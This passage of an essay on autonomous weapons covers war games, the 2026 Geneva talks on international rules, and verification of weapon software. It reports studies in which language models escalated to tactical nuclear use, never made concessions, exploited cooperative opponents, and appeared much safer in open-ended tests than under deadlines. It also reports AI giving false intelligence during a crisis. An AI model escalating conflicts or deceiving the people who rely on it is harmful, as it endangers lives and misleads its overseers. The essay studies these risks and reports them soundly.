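Trading programs produced a failure like this on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 9 percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss in less than an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traces the crash to one firm's attempt to protect itself against falling prices. The firm set out to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Its program sold at a rate of 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price.

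Other firms' programs, built to trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. the price fell by about 3 percent, and traders who exploit price gaps between markets spread the fall to shares. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the 15 seconds from 2:45:13 the fast programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised trading volume, and the first firm's program responded to higher volume by selling faster.

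At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. According to the regulators' account, quoted in Drum (2010), buyers began to return during the pause and prices stabilised when trading resumed. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Nobody can order two opposing navies' drones to pause, or undo a sinking afterwards. A navy can program its own drones to pause when an encounter speeds up, but it may lose them if the enemy's drones keep going. CNAS, the think tank where Scharre works, warned in 2021 that people may find it much harder to end a war once combat is too fast for them to follow.

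The comparison fits some weapons better than others. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, points out that defences against cyberattack and jamming must react at machine speed, while loitering weapons and swarms are often slow enough for people to take part in decisions. Two drone boats would manoeuvre around each other over seconds or minutes, so a supervisor with a working radio link might still have time to intervene.

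### The RAND war game

A crisis can also get out of control at human speed. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game at RAND, an American research organisation. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all fielded large numbers of autonomous systems. Human players made the governments' choices, including how much freedom to give their machines. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the main moves:

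1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, with little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
2. Japan and the United States held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
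4. China began using submarines and drones to keep Japanese ships in port, and sank an unmanned cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. They then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at both fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The game ended with China declaring victory and the Americans considering an attack on its carriers.

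RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. But in the Sasakawa account, slower misunderstandings seem to have mattered at least as much. The Americans could not interpret a blockade that software had designed, and China may have thought that sinking an empty ship carried little risk.

RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, which was roughly how Japan and the United States operated. China left many decisions to AI while its crews faced the danger. But China also kept the initiative, which made the safer arrangement look like the losing one. A government worried about falling behind could easily conclude, wrongly, that it should leave more decisions to AI.

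Players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to show resolve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and a threat can be more credible if the leader who makes it has given up the power to back down. But the rival has to know about the setting, and a missile battery may look exactly the same in automatic and manual modes, as the Kargu-2 drone does.

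One game is weak evidence of how often such a crisis would escalate. With one escalation in one game, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. There was also no matching game without autonomous weapons to show whether the same players would have gone to war anyway. The game is more useful for finding misunderstandings that planners had not thought of, such as the one-ship blockade.

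### An accident that 214 experts had to handle

A later game put 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams, which advised the US president in a crisis near Taiwan. The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), describes an AI system that coordinates the defences of an American carrier group. In the scenario, the system has passed all its tests but has no record in a real crisis, and it is 25 to 30 percent more effective when it fires without waiting for a person.

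In the script, the president switched the system on regardless of what the teams recommended. The system then misfired and caused casualties among China's maritime militia, whose small vessels had been harassing the American ships. Because the accident was scripted, the game can't show how likely such an accident is, only how people respond to one.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) told some teams that the system was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate. Neither this information nor the crew's level of training had a detectable effect on what the experts recommended. Forty-eight teams are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result weakens the hope that test results will restrain leaders in a crisis. After the accident, 94 percent of the teams that had already acted aggressively did so again, and 65 percent of those that had tried to calm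 the situation also acted aggressively.

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), the journalist Joshua Keating describes playing a version of the game from the Chinese side. Every group kept a human in the loop, even as the crisis got worse, but the script still had the Chinese system open fire on an American ship.

### Language models as players

Lamparth and colleagues also gave their game to three OpenAI models, running 80 simulated games for each configuration. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but the two newer models also chose more often to let the AI weapon select targets. Telling the models that every player was a pacifist, or an "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference, which makes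 them poor substitutes for a group of people who disagree.

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models ran several invented countries at once. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some built up their arms against each other, and in rare cases this ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

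In 2025, Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had newer models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, making nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this made it lose. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne then had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever made a concession, even when it was losing.

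Payne's simulation also included accidents. It occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model about the mistake. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated its choice. The actions it had chosen, which scored 725 and 950, were already extreme.

Time limits also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. Even so, a tester who tried only the open-ended games would have thought the model much safer than it was.

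No people played Payne's games, so the 95 percent can't be compared with a human rate. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract games like these offer limited insight into how real wars escalate. Results also depend on how researchers phrase the questions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, five times each. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear force in 8 to 23 percent of answers, and no model chose to use it more than 1.9 percent of the time.

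Part of the gap between 1.9 and 95 percent exists because each game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision independently carried a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in models and scenarios, and from each side reacting to the other's last move.

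Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. When they repeated an escalation question with the options in a different order, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. A government might not be able to predict its own model's output in a crisis, and its rival would find it even harder to predict.

These results apply more directly to decision-support systems, which already use language models to help plan strikes, than to drone boats, whose software would have a much narrower job than these models did. Keating notes that other researchers have got less aggressive advice by changing the instructions, so a careful user could reduce the risk.

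### An encounter near Taiwan

False information from AI has already caused alarm between the United States and China. In September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had received false intelligence from AI about a Chinese ship during the Iran war. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, treats the incident as a near-miss between nuclear powers. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, sees it as showing the limits of keeping a human in the loop.

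Autonomous boats could cause a similar scare with no human in the loop. Suppose an armed American drone boat is following a Chinese one through the Taiwan Strait during a tense week, and jamming has cut both boats' radio links. The Chinese boat swerves to avoid a fishing vessel that the American boat's camera has missed. The American software classifies the swerve as an attempt to ram and turns hard to get clear, which points its gun at the Chinese boat. The Chinese software, which is allowed to fire on a vessel that aims at it, fires. The American boat shoots back, misses, and kills two sailors on a Chinese coastguard ship behind its target.

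Chinese leaders now have to decide whether American leaders ordered the attack. American leaders know they didn't, but they may not know whether a local officer did or someone tampered with the software. The boat's records may have sunk with it. An American denial would not settle the question, because American leaders would also have reason to deny a deliberate attack.

How guilty Washington looks depends on what Beijing believed beforehand. Let *p* be the chance, in Beijing's view, that the United States would order such an attack that week, and *q* the chance that an American weapon would attack by mistake if there were no order. If an ordered attack would look exactly the same, Bayes' rule puts the probability that there was an order at *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). With invented numbers:

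| | Beijing thinks accidents are rare (*q* = 1%) | Beijing thinks accidents are common (*q* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Calm week (*p* = 0.1%)** | 9% | 1% |
| **Tense week (*p* = 10%)** | 92% | 53% |

If a drone kills two people on the other side, their deaths look like a probable accident when relations are calm but an almost certain attack when they are tense. A mistake also looks more deliberate when the weapon seems reliable, so a government that boasts about its drones or hides their accidents will find it harder to convince a rival that the next accident was a malfunction.

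Underwater drones would make the problem worse. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says long-range ones are harder to trace to their owner than crewed submarines and less able to assess a situation and decide what to do. The victim of an attack might then have to guess who sent the drone as well as whether anyone had ordered it to attack.

People can choose to ignore a provocation. In the Hoover briefing, Chinese militia fire on an American helicopter, and the American commander decides not to shoot back. An autonomous boat would hold fire in the same situation only if its designers had provided for that. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

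The two countries have so far resolved real accidents between them through diplomacy. In 1999 American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake and killed three people. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. Both times, the governments had days to investigate and negotiate. They might not have that time if other armed drones nearby were already responding to the first shots.

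### When only a drone is lost

Drones can also calm a crisis, because a government that loses one has no deaths to avenge. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he stopped a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, because killing an estimated 150 people was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". American officials said the United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

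Other drone losses led to even less retaliation. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and forced it down. The United States protested and continued its flights. These cases fit RAND's view that losing machines creates less pressure to retaliate than losing people, but they are too few to establish a rule, and the governments involved may have wanted to avoid war anyway.

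Drones may attract attacks because they carry no crew. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, an Iranian commander said that an American aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying nearby, and that Iran had chosen not to hit it. If he was telling the truth, having an uncrewed target let Iran attack while limiting the risk of war. RAND found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than unmanned ones for a similar reason.

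Even if shooting down a drone is less likely to start a war than shooting down a crewed aircraft, more frequent attacks could cancel out that benefit. Suppose the chance of war is 20 percent for each crewed aircraft shot down and 3 percent for each drone. If a rival would shoot down one crewed aircraft in a decade but ten drones, the drones would carry a 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent, chance of war. These numbers are made up, and with five drones shot down instead of ten, the chance would be about 14 percent, lower than for the crewed aircraft.

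The reassuring cases also all involve attacks on drones. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, the other side has a reason to retaliate, even if nobody was aboard the weapon.

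## The Geneva talks on international rules

Two rivals that would both prefer to test their weapons properly need a way to assure each other that they are doing so. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Their draft in the summer of 2026 required such weapons to be predictable and reliable, but they removed both words before adopting it in September.

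The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. One protocol bans weapons that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect, and another bans lasers designed to blind people. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains. The major military powers might not take part without that rule, but it also limits any agreement to what the least willing state will accept.

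In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) to draft elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both treaties and non-binding texts. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which met for 30 days over three years.

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) sets out draft rules in two tiers. The first tier prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that troops cannot use lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Under the second tier, which regulates the rest, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time. They should also test it, including in realistic simulations.

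The first tier adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The second tier adds more, because the law of war does not specify how long a drone may search for targets or what tests it must pass before deployment.

The group also agreed on which weapons it was regulating. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put on record on 4 September that a weapon counts if it is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. Choosing a particular formation counts as a human selection, but choosing a class of target does not, which matches the Pentagon's distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. On this reading, a drone with an autonomous mode seems to count even when a pilot is flying it, which would avoid arguments about which mode a Kargu-2 was in.

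### How "predictable" and "reliable" came and went

The December 2025 draft did not use the words "predictability" or "reliability". It asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects "can be adequately anticipated and controlled", which is close to predictability, but it had no equivalent for reliability. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in a January meeting wanted the words restored because states had agreed on such language earlier.

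According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also required traceability and explainability, which roughly mean being able to reconstruct what a weapon did and understand why.

Delegates then debated how strict the requirement should be. Mexico welcomed it on 2 September, according to the United Nations transcript *6th Meeting* (2026). Australia wanted to keep a qualifier such as "adequately", because people need to foresee only enough to judge an attack. That is sensible, but it does not settle what failure rate would be adequate for a given weapon and place.

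On 3 September in den Bosch circulated a new version. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as part of the law of war or did not agree on their meaning, so he kept the terms but added explanations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea, Canada and France could accept the text as it stood, while Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium warned against weakening it further.

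The next day American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post report that IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* summarises. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that each delegation brought about ten lawyers and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The group adopted the result by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, after stopping the clock so that the date was officially still the 4th.

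Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists most of the cuts. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records delegates' statements at a preparatory meeting the following week, which reveal others.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | Required in July for the targeting functions | Both words gone; people must still be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
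| Traceability and explainability | Required in July | Gone |
| Testing | Realistic and varied conditions (July) | Technical details left for later talks, according to France |
| Modified weapons | New review if a change significantly affects targeting (December) | Left for later talks, according to France and the United States |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use (December) | References to design and development gone |
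| Law | International law, especially the law of war | The law of war only |
| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations (December) | Gone |

The entry on modified weapons matters as much as the one on reliability, because a drone's software may change every week. Without a rule on modifications, a state could review only the first version.

The Post also reported that a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack had been removed. If it had applied to every target, it would have banned autonomous weapons, since a weapon whose targets a person must approve is semi-autonomous. The drafts seem to have been less strict than that. The December version required a human to assess legal obligations, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from 1 September, describes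 a chain of command through which a human could make that assessment. A commander might have met the requirement by making it before launch.

### The American and Russian reasons

Russia rejects new restrictions in principle. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they can reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how its own people control them.

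The United States presented its objections as a matter of legal accuracy. On 3 September its delegate wanted the text to state legal principles correctly and distinguish them clearly from everything else, and noted that states belong to different treaties. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the United States had refused the term "human control" in March and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Delegates later referred to the agreed phrase as "control and human judgment", which may let a state argue that the control need not be human.

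The United States also lobbied for its position. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported US and Russian resistance on the last day of the talks. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States had formally approached at least six governments about the draft, and one of the diplomats saw this as an effort to reach consensus.

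The legal argument has some force. If a text says that the law requires reliability but does not define it, any accident could lead to an accusation of lawbreaking. But the drafters could have avoided this by recommending reliability instead of requiring it, as the December draft had already done for testing by using "should" instead of "must". The legal argument therefore does not explain why the words were removed completely.

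The Pentagon requires realistic testing in its own Directive, so it does not object to reliable weapons. Washington more likely wants to set and interpret such standards itself. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. South Korea's East Asia Institute, which 凤凰网 cites, attributes the cuts to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI and to Russia's distrust of rules led by the West. Neither government answered the Post's questions.

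### Two more years

Support for a treaty grew quickly in 2026. Just over 40 states wanted to negotiate based on the draft when the March session opened, and more than 70 did by the end of that week. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. By November the number was around 100, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

Under the consensus rule, that majority could not start negotiations by itself. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them at the CCW's review conference in November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews, a Turkish news channel, reports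 that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

The experts now have to deliver a result by a deadline. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. But the members will again need consensus, so any state that dislikes the result can block it.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as supporters of the 1997 landmine ban did. In the UN General Assembly, a majority is enough. The Assembly passed a resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia against, according to CIVICUS's *Killer robots*. In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

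A treaty without the United States and China would do little about a race between them, although it might influence the allies that host or help build their weapons. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban can count as successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. South Africa wants a treaty but opposes moving the talks out of the CCW, because the CCW includes states with very different security interests.

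### What China and the Red Cross would ban

China has called for rules but has not committed to the kind of treaty most states want. In September its delegate welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate, but did not say whether the outcome should be binding.

A 2022 Chinese working paper distinguishes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China would ban, from "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations.

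Critics consider this definition too narrow because a weapon apparently has to have all five features. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, and indiscriminate attacks are already illegal. Adding an off switch would exempt almost any weapon from the ban. A swarm that chose its own targets over Taiwan could stay legal if an officer could recall it.

China's conditions for acceptable weapons are stricter. The weapons must be reliable and remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. A drone that has lost its radio link would fail the last condition but might not have all five features of an unacceptable weapon. The paper leaves that drone's status unclear, although working through jamming is one of the main reasons to build autonomous drones.

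The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a much broader ban, covering unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people, with restrictions on the rest. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

The ICRC would also limit the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Unlike a tank, a bus can change its function. It may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but it may be carrying civilians again by the afternoon. The July draft had already dropped an earlier restriction of this kind.

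A ban on weapons that target people would be easier to state clearly than a ban on unpredictable ones. Predictability is a matter of degree and varies with the surroundings, so states would first have to agree on how to measure it. CNAS finds that simple rules such as "no gas" work better than ambiguous ones, and that states rarely give up a weapon that offers a decisive advantage. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers as proof that early action can work, but armies lost little by accepting that ban, since they may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

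### Inspecting software

Even a clear rule needs a way to detect violations. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a drone's autonomy lies largely in its software, which an engineer can change after the inspectors leave. If inspectors examined the code once a year and the manufacturer updated it weekly, they would see one version in 52.

They would also need proof that the drones were running the code they had seen. A rival that studied the code could learn how to fool the drones. CNAS describes this as a general problem of arms control, where the openness that reassures a competitor can also reveal weaknesses. In September, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data.

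Inspecting records of attacks would avoid some of these problems. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed such a system in 2013. A state would record each attack, including the operator's commands, and use a mathematical function to turn the record into a short code called a hash. It would give the hash to an international body and keep the record secret. If another state later questioned the attack, inspectors could ask for the record and calculate the hash again. If the record had been altered, the new hash would not match the original.

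A hash reveals later tampering with a record, but not whether the record was false from the start. If a drone leaves no record, the best evidence may be wreckage, as it was at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station. None of these methods would let a rival find out how many trials a weapon went through before troops received it.

### Measures short of a treaty

Some smaller steps need less verification, but only a few would make it easier for a state to finish its tests:

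| Proposal | Effect on the pressure to skip tests |
|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | Removes it for those weapons, if each side trusts the other to comply |
| Limit to objects that are military by nature | Little; some errors become less likely to kill civilians |
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Reduces it, if states agree on a test for predictability |
| Political declaration | Little, unless both rivals endorse it |
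| Shared test standards | Reduces it if each side would test when it expects the other to |
| Incident hotline | None, and possibly a small increase |
| Rules for unmanned vessels | Some, because testers know more about what they will meet |

The United States launched a political declaration on military AI and autonomy in February 2023. It calls for testing throughout a system's life, senior oversight of high-risk uses and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It may improve practice among American allies, but it gives American commanders no reassurance about Chinese drone swarms.

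Shared test standards could help more. In the stag hunt version of the earlier worked example, a state should field its weapon early if it thinks its rival is more than 20 percent likely to do so. If exchanges about testing reduced that estimate from 30 to 10 percent, the state would do better to finish its tests. Each side could publish its methods, such as the number of trials and the range of weather conditions tested, without revealing where its weapons fail. These exchanges would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma version, or if neither side believed the other.

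A hotline would help states deal with the aftermath of an accident if each side believed the other's explanation. By making accidents less damaging, it could also make early fielding more attractive. In the original worked example, a state should test if the expected loss from an accident is 12, but field early if a hotline reduces that loss to 9. A hotline between nuclear powers is still worth having, because the accidents it is meant to contain could be far worse than any in that example.

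Rules for unmanned vessels could build on existing rules for crewed ships. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would not simulate attacks on each other. The American and Chinese navies both accept a voluntary 2014 code that discourages aiming weapons at other ships. In 2021 CNAS proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It might set minimum distances, or require armed boats to respond to a threatening move with a weaker one.

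Such rules would help testers too. If both patrol boats in the earlier example had to keep each response to at most 0.95 times the threat, every exchange would reduce the threat by nearly a tenth. Each side could then test against the agreed limit instead of a guess about its rival. Other navies could also see some violations without inspecting any code.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not cover drone boats or swarms. In February 2026, both countries declined to sign a joint declaration at a summit in Spain on military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

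Exchanges about testing may have better prospects than a new declaration. At the September preparatory meeting, the American delegate proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons, in order to build confidence. India also wanted to share good practice. China supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW, so the next two years of meetings could let American and Chinese officials compare how they test these weapons, even if they never agree on a treaty.
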